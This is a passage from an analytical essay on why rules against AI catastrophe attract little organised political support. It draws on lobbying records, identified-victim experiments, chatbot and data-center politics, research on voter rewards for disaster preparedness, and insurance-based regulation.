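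Advocacy groups have much less money. *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an OpenSecrets analysis republished by Truthout, found that organisations concerned with AI governance typically spend in the low six figures or less, while Microsoft spent $10.1 million on lobbying of all kinds in 2025. But two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, so outsiders cannot check whether a few rich supporters pay for it. In the 2026 midterms, however, safety and populist committees outspent the industry's, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to a count reported in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

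State lobbying is a closer test of Olson's theory because it can be tied to particular bills. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The trade groups NetChoice and American Innovators Network also lobbied against the act. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes how they pressed the governor to reject it after the legislature passed it. Olson's theory would predict the use of trade groups, since they let a handful of firms share the cost of a campaign, but it fits the outcome less well, because the governor signed the bill.

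### Do large firms want the rules?

Some of the firms that pay for the rules may also gain from them. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can give them what they cannot get for themselves, such as subsidies, fixed prices and barriers against new competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture, and in Wilson's scheme it is client politics. Space Daily reports that David Sacks, as the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

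A fixed cost takes a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. Ten million dollars is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. But SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, and a start-up is unlikely to train a covered model. *SB 53 FAQs* cites expert estimates that a training run at the law's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, and names only OpenAI and xAI as developers known at the time to have met both of the bill's conditions. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that the few companies covered by a stricter rule, which would require developers to present a structured argument that a model is safe, could absorb the cost. If these rules protect anyone from competition, they probably protect the largest companies from mid-sized ones just above the $500 million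 threshold.

Large firms could also gain from rules that bind their rivals. A company that already spends $10 million a year on precautions loses little from a law requiring them, and benefits if less careful competitors have to spend the same. A California State Senate press release described SB 53 as turning the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law to "establish a level playing field". Yet Meta and OpenAI were among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents, according to Government Technology. Either their voluntary precautions fell short of what the bill required, or they wanted to remain free to drop them. In either case, they do not appear to have sought the law to hold back competitors.

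There is better evidence that the industry influenced the wording. Before the RAISE Act took effect, New York replaced it with an amended text more than twice as long, which copies large sections of SB 53 almost word for word. San Francisco Public Press says this shows the industry can get the language it prefers. Part of the copying has a more innocent explanation, since two matching laws are cheaper for companies to follow than two different ones, and the public need not be any less safe. That does not explain the bar on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 has no such bar and leaves the decision to each company's own safety plan.

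### Diffuse groups that won

Environmental law is the standard counterexample to Olson. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 almost without opposition, even though clean air benefits everyone and the cost fell largely on car makers, power companies and factories. Wilson treated laws of this kind as typical of entrepreneurial politics. Senator Edmund Muskie championed clean air, as the lawyer Ralph Nader had championed safer cars a few years earlier, and both became famous for it. Because a reputation is a private reward, an ambitious politician may organise support for a law even when the ordinary people who would benefit from it will not.

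The Clean Air Act also let private citizens sue polluters, which gave environmental groups power that lasted after public excitement faded. Illinois's AI law gives citizens no such right. People could also see and smell polluted air, whereas nobody has yet experienced an AI catastrophe.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives another reason why a group's size may not decide the outcome. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Managers usually got what they wanted while voters ignored the issue, because politicians relied on the managers' expertise and had nothing to gain by opposing them. When an issue became prominent, as executive pay did, business lost much of that advantage.

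On this view, AI companies should have the least success in influencing whether a law passes, which newspapers cover, and the most in shaping its details, which newspapers mostly ignore. California requires a loss of control to be reported only if someone is hurt or killed, which is the kind of detail Culpepper had in mind. In New York, the companies failed to stop the RAISE Act but got a text much closer to the one they preferred, which also fits this view.

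Olson's theory does not easily explain changes over time, because the numbers of citizens and firms hardly vary from year to year. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic AI risk. One of its backers told Pluribus News that venture capitalists had activated a network of AI companies and mounted an opposition campaign out of proportion to public opinion. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Greater public attention might explain the difference, but the second bill also required less of developers, which would have given them less reason to fight it.

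## Why is there no organised group of victims?

Campaigns for clean air and safer cars drew support from people who had already suffered, such as residents of smoggy cities and families who had lost someone in a crash. Rules to prevent an AI catastrophe have no such supporters yet. How much this matters depends on how much victims have helped laws succeed in other fields.

### Identified and statistical lives

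The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical lives in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". If newspapers report that a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, he wrote, strangers will send money. If they report that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, and that slightly more patients will die, few readers will respond. The patients' lives are statistical because nobody can say which of them will die.

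Nobody can know in advance who the victims of an AI catastrophe would be, which could weaken support for prevention in two ways. Strangers may feel less sympathy for people they cannot picture, and the future victims cannot organise because they do not know they will be victims. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect on sympathy.

In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tested whether people give more simply because the victim has already been determined. In a laboratory game, participants who had kept their money could give some to others who had lost theirs. Participants learned nothing about the recipient, but they gave more if the experimenters had already picked the recipient's number than if the experimenters were about to pick it. People also gave more to Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, when its letter described a family that "has been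 selected" for a house rather than one that "will be selected".

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each earned $5 for an unrelated survey and then received a letter asking them to donate to Save the Children. Some saw a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and gave $2.83 on average. Others read figures about food shortages affecting millions of Africans and gave an average of $1.17.

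Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In that group, the average gift was $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson nearly closed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. In a later experiment with 159 people, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. If these results hold for politics, explaining the arithmetic of expected loss may make the public more consistent without making it more willing to pay for prevention.

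### How strong is the effect?

Later research casts doubt on the size of the effect and perhaps on its existence. *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), a meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Identification therefore explains about 0.25% (0.05 squared) of the variation in how much people help. The effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when the appeal showed a photograph of a single poor child.

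Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, their confidence interval for the effect ran from zero to 0.3% of the variation. The effect in the first of the original experiments was about 6%. The replication therefore contradicts the large effect that made the experiments famous, but is compatible with the very small one in the meta-analysis.

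A second replication, *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024), also failed. It repeated, with 2,003 Americans, another well-known experiment. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, it found no difference between people's willingness to contribute to a single identified victim and to a single unidentified one.

Sympathy for identified people therefore looks too weak to explain much about which laws pass. But the experiments measured one-off gifts of a few dollars from strangers, and victims can affect politics without this bias. A bereaved mother may spend years on a campaign even if her effort barely changes the chance of success, which Olson's self-interested citizen would not do. Reporters and legislators will also want to hear from her because she can describe what happened.

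### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In the "tragedy of the commons", people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each take too much and ruin it. They can often see the damage growing, and some societies learn from it and set limits. The legal scholar Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, describes a different problem, in which a disaster is so rare that societies get no chance to learn from experience.

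He gives three main reasons why people neglect such risks. One is the "unavailability heuristic". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they recall an example, so they dismiss a disaster with no recent example. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that the same habit leads people to take excessive precautions when a vivid example is available. A public that ignores AI catastrophe today could therefore demand excessive precautions after the first one.

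Another reason is "mass numbing", in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even shrink. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tended to attract less help. But it is unclear whether this applies to a disaster that kills everyone. Small and colleagues describe research in which people cared more about ten deaths in a community of 200 than about ten deaths among millions, because they responded to the proportion who died. By that reasoning, human extinction should alarm people most, since everyone would die.

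Wiener calls the third reason "underdeterrence", since lawsuits and punishment deter little if the disaster would bankrupt whoever caused it or destroy the courts.

For these reasons, Wiener expects experts to worry about rare catastrophes more than the public does, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. Opinion about AI in general follows the usual pattern. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 51% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. But the survey was about daily life, which the public has plenty of experience with, so it does not directly test Wiener's claim about catastrophes.

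Some officials recognise the pattern he describes. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants from Britain, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several thought that governments would improve their defences only after a sizeable disaster. A UN official responsible for health security said in early 2020, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Nathan and Hyams found most of the interviewees through personal contacts, so the group may not be typical of policymakers.

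Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience is the best argument for acting in advance, more so than uncertainty itself. He also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can create or worsen another risk.

### Bereaved families and chatbot laws

Some AI harms do have named victims, so AI policy offers a rough test of how much victims matter. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, then campaigned for a California bill, SB 243, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced in January 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT, and Adam's father testified to the US Senate in September.

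The table compares California's two best-known bills on chatbots and children with its two best-known bills on catastrophic risk.

| Bill | Subject | Introduced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 |
| AB 1064 | Chatbots and children | February 2025 | Vetoed, October 2025 |
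| SB 243 | Chatbots and children | January 2025 | Signed, October 2025 |

Governor Newsom signed one bill of each kind and vetoed a stricter one. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. He objected that it might in practice ban children from using such products. SB 243, which he signed, lost the support of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, after late amendments. Four bills are too few to establish a success rate, but nothing in these outcomes suggests that bereaved families could overcome the governor's reluctance to burden the industry.

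All four bills took about eight or nine months, but this is weak evidence of their popularity because the legislative calendar largely determines the timing. The time each cause took to produce a law is more informative. California enacted SB 243 a year after Garcia's lawsuit, while its first catastrophe-specific rule came almost 20 months after the introduction of SB 1047. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed safeguards for companion chatbots in January 2025, and they became law with the state budget in May. She signed the RAISE Act nine months after its introduction, and settling the final text took three more months.

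Victims may have had more influence on what the laws contain. SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general. One would expect this difference if the people asking for SB 243 had already been to court.

In Congress, named victims had one clear success, the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Two teenagers, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, campaigned for it after classmates circulated fake nude pictures of them. Only two members of the House voted against it, and President Trump signed it in May 2025, eleven months after it was first introduced. Congress had passed no comparable bill on frontier AI safety by the end of November 2026.

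Bereaved parents had also lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required social media platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. Senators introduced it in February 2022, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The two bills differed in how much they would cost the industry. Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act, while NetChoice, the trade group that later lobbied against the RAISE Act, opposed the Kids Online Safety Act. Victims can help get a bill noticed, and members of Congress find it awkward to vote against them, but opponents can still prevent a vote.

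### Neighbours of data centers

People have also organised against data centers before suffering the harm they fear. The location of a proposed data center is known, so its neighbours can tell in advance that they would bear the noise and the demand for water. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed building data centers in their own communities, as did 52% of Republicans, according to TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

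In the November 2026 midterms, voters in various localities decided 41 measures on data centers, most of them to ban, pause or restrict construction. Opponents of data centers won all but two, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), while TPM reports only one defeat. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also included opposition to data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

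This success suggests that a cause can attract an organised group without any deaths, but only if people know beforehand that they are likely to be affected. People can't tell in advance where a future AI catastrophe will strike. A cyberattack on a power grid might cut off Ohio or Oregon, so residents of those states have no more reason than anyone else to organise against it.

Most opponents of data centers are worried about something other than catastrophe. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale use. Concern about AI's environmental effects had grown over the previous year, according to a poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where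 Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A county ban on a data center protects the local water supply but does not make AI models safer.

### What do surveys and exit polls measure?

Many people say they worry about AI catastrophe when pollsters ask. In a 2025 YouGov poll, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The Gallup question covers leaked bank details as well as catastrophes, so it doesn't measure how many people would accept slower progress to prevent a disaster.

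Worry also does not necessarily lead to action. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The index is better evidence of the order of the harms than of the size of the gaps between them. Environmental damage scored highest even though it is also spread over many unidentified people, so the low score for extinction probably has other causes as well, such as doubt that it will happen or that a petition could prevent it.

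The 2026 exit polls do not show that AI safety has become an election issue, though they are sometimes taken as a sign of it. Most voters called AI and data centers a major factor, but one question covered both subjects, so a voter worried about electricity bills and a voter worried about engineered pandemics could have given the same answer. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) even describes the question's subject as "AI data centers", which would mean the question was about the facilities rather than AI in general.

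CBS News reports that most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose a data center in their community, while people who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But the voters who saw harm may have been thinking of lost jobs, fake videos or cheating in schools rather than a catastrophe.

Other polls suggest that even data centers were seldom the deciding issue. In an October NBC News poll cited by Reason, only 3% of voters chose AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. This does not contradict the exit polls, since a person can call several issues major but choose only one as the most important. Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* reports that 88% of people who voted for Democratic House candidates would oppose a data center in their community and 65% thought AI would mostly hurt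 society, but fewer than 30% called data centers crucial to their vote. When those voters chose the nation's top issue from a list, AI was not on it.

To find out whether concern about AI catastrophe affects votes, pollsters would have to ask about it separately from data centers, jobs and child safety, and then ask whether it had changed anyone's choice of candidate. Without such polling, elected officials have little evidence that voters would punish inaction on catastrophic risk. Roughly half of Democratic House voters thought neither party could handle AI better than the other, so politicians also have little idea what these voters would reward.

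### Could anyone stand in for the victims?

Olson thought that when large groups lobby, they mostly do so through organisations that people join for other reasons. A union attracts members by bargaining over their wages, and can then use its staff and dues for politics. An existing organisation might therefore take up catastrophic risk even though nobody would found one for that purpose.

Workers and parents are both large groups. In ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), 15% of voters live in a household with a union member and 22% have children under 18. SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, supported SB 1047 in 2024. But union leaders answer to members whose jobs AI may change, and labour groups in California put more effort into SB 7, a 2025 bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Newsom vetoed both bills. A union that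 wins protection for jobs has little reason to keep spending its members' dues on reducing the risk from pathogens.

Parents have shown that a campaign about one harm can lead to a wider law. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media, and her father became a prominent campaigner for regulation. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers terrorism and fraud as well as harm to children. The law took six years, and Parliament could extend the same duties to other harms because they all reached people through the same platforms. An AI company's procedure for responding to suicidal teenagers, by contrast, does not help stop its model from designing a weapon. A general duty on developers to investigate and report serious incidents might help with both problems, and families who have sued chatbot companies would have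 their own reasons to support it.

These groups do not have to compete for the public's attention. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about AI's immediate harms. A coalition could therefore campaign on both, but its members would still have to agree on which demand to drop if a legislator would accept only one.

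Employees of AI companies are a much smaller group, but they know more about the danger and might see warning signs before anyone else. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, but he vetoed it. SB 53 later gave some employees legal protection when they report a catastrophic danger. Employees still have reasons to keep quiet, because many own shares in their company and any of them may want another job in the industry.

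## Do voters reward prevention?

When no organised group is asking for protection, politicians must act on their own initiative, and they are more likely to do so if they expect voters to reward them. AI policy is too new to have much of an electoral record. Political scientists have mostly studied whether voters reward prevention by looking at floods, storms and other natural disasters, where they can compare what governments spent with how people voted.

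### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county-level votes in every state except Alaska in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency plans for earthquakes. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, about 6 cents for every dollar of relief.

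Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, because counties differ in many ways that could affect both spending and votes. They adjusted for the national swing at each election, the damage the county had suffered and its previous vote. When relief in the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per resident, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that the party gained one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief.

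The party made no measurable gain from preparedness spending. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the same increase in that spending would have gained it at most about 0.1 points.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief only when the money went directly to recipients such as families and farmers, not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending pays for shared benefits, so the researchers could not test whether voters would reward a precaution they received personally, such as a grant to raise their house above flood level. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which counts against the idea that they credit the wrong president. Short memories do not explain the pattern, since relief paid over three years had about the same effect as relief paid in the final year.

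### Where the $15 comes from

Healy and Malhotra tested whether preparedness does enough good to deserve voters' attention. Comparing counties, they estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over the two previous election cycles reduced damage in the current cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth $49.4 million. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the 1% increase cost $6.7 million. By this estimate, each $1 spent avoided $7.37 of damage.

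That figure covers only one cycle, and a levee keeps working for longer. Healy and Malhotra assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defences wear out at 6% a year. Over four years, these rates make each cycle's benefit worth about 68% of the one before. If the first cycle is discounted too, the total is

$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 + …) ≈ $15

The margin of error around the 0.105% allows a total return anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average for past projects, and the next project would probably achieve less because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. Even $3 would still be a good return. Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending another $1 per American on preparedness, $291 million in all, would bring a net gain of about $4 billion.

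### Sensible voters might still punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that voters could behave this way even if they were fully rational. In the model, voters don't know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on preventing disasters, yet they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

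An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 80 of every 100 politicians are honest, and the other 20 care more about paying their friends for useless construction than about re-election. Voters can see whether a politician has built a levee, but not whether the district needed it. A quarter of districts need one. Honest politicians build only in those districts, while corrupt ones always build. So 20 of the 40 politicians who build are corrupt, while all 60 who don't build are honest.

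Voters therefore have good reason to distrust a politician who builds a levee, so an honest politician who wants another term won't build one even when it is needed. Voters know that some districts lack protection they need, but voting out an incumbent who built nothing would replace someone honest with a newcomer who has a one-in-five chance of being corrupt.

Voters have a similar problem with AI rules, because few people can judge whether a compulsory audit makes a model safer or merely creates work for auditors. David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic uses fear to capture its regulators encourages voters to suspect that people who propose such rules are serving themselves. If Gailmard and Patty are right, telling voters that catastrophe is possible will not help much, because the voters in their model already want more protection and need a way to tell useful rules from wasteful ones.

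### What people say they want

Surveys suggest more voter support for prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the federal government does.

Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through disasters were no keener on preparedness than anyone else. This held for both respondents' own reports and official records of damage and injuries in their counties. The finding matters for the argument about missing victims because, although a few survivors may campaign for years, suffering a disaster does not seem to make people in general want more prevention.

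Information about the benefits of preparedness had a modest effect. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those respondents raised their allocation to preparedness by about $5 million, from a starting average of $44 million. A second experiment asked about a dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage. Most people liked the dam whether it cost $14 million or $2 million, and the lower price raised support by less than 5 points on a 100-point scale.

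*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against the view that voters are short-sighted. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Arguments for relief reduced support for putting prevention first, but it stayed well above support for putting relief first. A second survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent, found somewhat less enthusiasm for spending, but respondents still favored prevention over relief.

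Gilens and colleagues also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster policy. If the money went to prevention, the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor was 9.9 percentage points higher than if the governor had not increased spending. For relief, the difference was only 1.5 points.

Real votes provide some evidence that people will pay for disaster prevention when asked directly. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums since 1990 in which legislators asked voters to approve a measure devoted to disaster prevention. Nine passed, or 82%, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is especially popular, and some took place soon after a disaster.

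### Why popular policies might win no votes

People may support prevention without noticing which politicians provide it. In the three years before the 2000 election, the federal government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. A family knows if it received a cheque after a flood, but probably does not know that an agency spent a dollar or two per head on defences. The survey tells respondents what the governor did, so they do not have to notice it themselves. It also tells them that the money went to prevention, so they do not have to wonder, as Gailmard and Patty's voters do, whether it went to the governor's friends.

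In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% better in counties that took part than elsewhere. They could not rule out other differences between the counties, so this only hints that voters reward prevention they can see. However, they found no sign that voters responded to larger preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice.

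Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. Gilens and colleagues report that respondents in the same study wanted their states to spend about six times as much on both. Legislators who assume that voters don't care about preparedness have little reason to publicise it, so voters don't learn which politicians to credit for it.

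In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short advises officials that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, has support from both parties and comes with an explanation of the losses it would avoid. Officials can provide the explanation themselves, but convincing voters that the spending is not wasteful is harder, and in Gailmard and Patty's model voters cannot check whether it is.

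### Impatience or distrust?

Voters might undervalue future protection because they are impatient, or because they doubt the government will deliver it. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews have studied both possibilities. Their paper *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2015) showed that support for long-term reforms depends on whether people trust the officials who would carry them out, according to Bechtel and Mannino.

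Healy and Malhotra's figures suggest that impatience alone cannot explain voters' reluctance to pay for prevention. A voter who believed that spending $1 now would prevent $7.37 of damage four years from now would refuse out of impatience only if they discounted the future at a rate of at least about 65% a year. But even a perfectly patient voter would refuse if they thought the government had less than a 14% chance of delivering the promised benefit.

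Bechtel and Mannino's survey still suggests that impatience plays a role. The most patient respondents allocated about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient, and their support for the dam was 6 to 7 points higher. General trust in politicians made no clear difference, perhaps because trust has two opposite effects. People who trust the government to build a good dam may also trust it to send generous relief after a flood.

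If distrust is the main obstacle, voters should accept costs more readily when a later government cannot easily cancel the benefits, for example because the budget is protected from elections. AI safety plans seem weak in this respect, since voters have to trust both the company that writes the plan and the officials who enforce it.

### A disaster that misses the election

Even attentive voters who trust the government would struggle to identify who had protected them from a rare disaster. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, its chance of happening in a four-year term is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. In the other 96% of terms, a politician who did nothing looks as successful as one who worked hard to prevent the disaster. A precaution that halves the risk would prevent a disaster in only about 2% of terms, and even then nobody would see that it had.

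Suppose voters think an incumbent is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that a careful one halves the yearly risk of disaster. The table shows how confident they should be, after four years without a disaster, that the incumbent was careful.

| Yearly risk under a careless incumbent | Risk over a four-year term | Confidence that the incumbent was careful after a quiet term |
|---|---|---|
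| 0.1% | 0.4% | 50.05% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 34% | 55% |

If the disaster happens, voters' confidence should fall to about a third in all three cases. Voters therefore learn something about the incumbent from a disaster, but almost nothing from a term without one unless the risk is very high. The politician also has to raise taxes or anger companies early to take the precaution, and may have left office before it takes effect.

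These incentives change if people think an AI catastrophe could happen within one term. If the yearly risk were 10%, halving it would prevent a catastrophe in about 16% of terms, and an incumbent who had done nothing would have a real chance of being blamed. Politicians would also favour measures that work quickly. A power to halt a dangerous model could matter before the next election, whereas Illinois's compulsory audits do not begin until January 2028.

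Forecasts differ on how large the danger is and how soon it might come. Toby Ord's 10% risk from AI over a century and Charles Jones's 1% over a decade both come to about 0.4% per term if spread evenly, as in the top row of the table. A 10% risk is also one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. If all of that risk fell within the next ten years, it would come to about 4% per term, as in the second row. Only someone who expects a catastrophe to be quite likely within a few years would choose the bottom row.

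These figures refer to extinction or near-extinction. A disaster that meets the 50-person threshold in the state laws should be more likely, and surviving voters could punish whoever had neglected the danger. Politicians would have no election to fear after an extinction. They would still want to save themselves and their families, but that motive depends on whether they believe the forecast, not on what voters think.

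### How far does the evidence from floods apply?

Some of the evidence should carry over to AI. A safety rule protects everyone without giving anyone money, and direct payments were the one feature that Healy and Malhotra found voters rewarding. The rule's success is also at least as hard to see as a levee's, since people can visit a levee and see it hold back water in an ordinary storm.

The evidence that preparedness works does not extend to AI catastrophes. Healy and Malhotra could estimate the return on flood defences because thousands of counties had suffered damage and received different amounts of money. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so nobody can tell voters that a dollar spent on testing models saves $15. Bechtel and Mannino's experiment suggests that such a figure would have only a modest effect, but without one it is harder to answer the suspicion that a rule is wasteful.

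It is less clear whether the popularity of prevention extends to AI catastrophes. In their 2023 survey, Gilens and colleagues found almost the same support for preventing public health disasters as for preventing natural ones. But Americans had just lived through a pandemic, and pandemics are a familiar threat. When Social Change Lab tested willingness to act on different harms from AI, human extinction came last. People may favour preventing disasters in general but doubt that AI will cause human extinction.

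Most of the research also concerns public spending, while catastrophe-specific AI rules mainly impose costs on companies. Voters may like a precaution better if it does not raise their taxes, but the companies can campaign against politicians who support it, as AI firms did in the 2026 midterms, when their opponents also campaigned. The closest comparison may be environmental regulation. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini) found that members of Congress were more likely to support such regulation after a hurricane hit their districts, and that this shift was associated with losing votes at later elections. The members who changed their positions were mainly those with safe seats, who were least likely to be defeated as a result.

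## Can insurance and liability fill the gap?

Private insurers might demand the precautions that politicians have little reason to require, because insurers lose money when accidents happen. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover against harm that its models do to other people, and its insurer puts the yearly chance of a full payout at 1%. The premium has to cover $10 million a year in expected claims, plus the insurer's costs and profit. If tighter containment of the models would halve the chance of a payout, the insurer can take up to $5 million off the premium, and the developer saves money if the containment costs less than the discount. The insurer can also make the measure a condition of cover, send inspectors to check it, make the developer pay the first part of every claim, or refuse to insure the developer.

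Fire insurers did something similar when electricity was new. In 1894 they backed a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) argues that the laboratory earned its authority while it answered to insurers who paid for its mistakes. He would make frontier developers carry liability insurance and have insurers judge their safety. The FRONTIER Act would give that job to licensed verification organizations, but developers would choose and pay them, much as issuers of securities chose and paid the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

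Insurance of this kind depends on liability, since a developer that owes nothing for the harm it causes has nothing to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to a suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others. American law makes liability claims against AI developers hard to win. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of an earlier article, an injured person must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not releasing the model does not count as one. Weil would apply strict liability to some AI harms, so that the developer pays even if nobody can prove it was careless.

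Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off, because it would duplicate insurance coverage and raise the total cost of insurance by more than the added safety is worth. This objection is strongest for everyday injuries, which victims' own policies often already cover.

### Where insurers reduced losses, and where they did not

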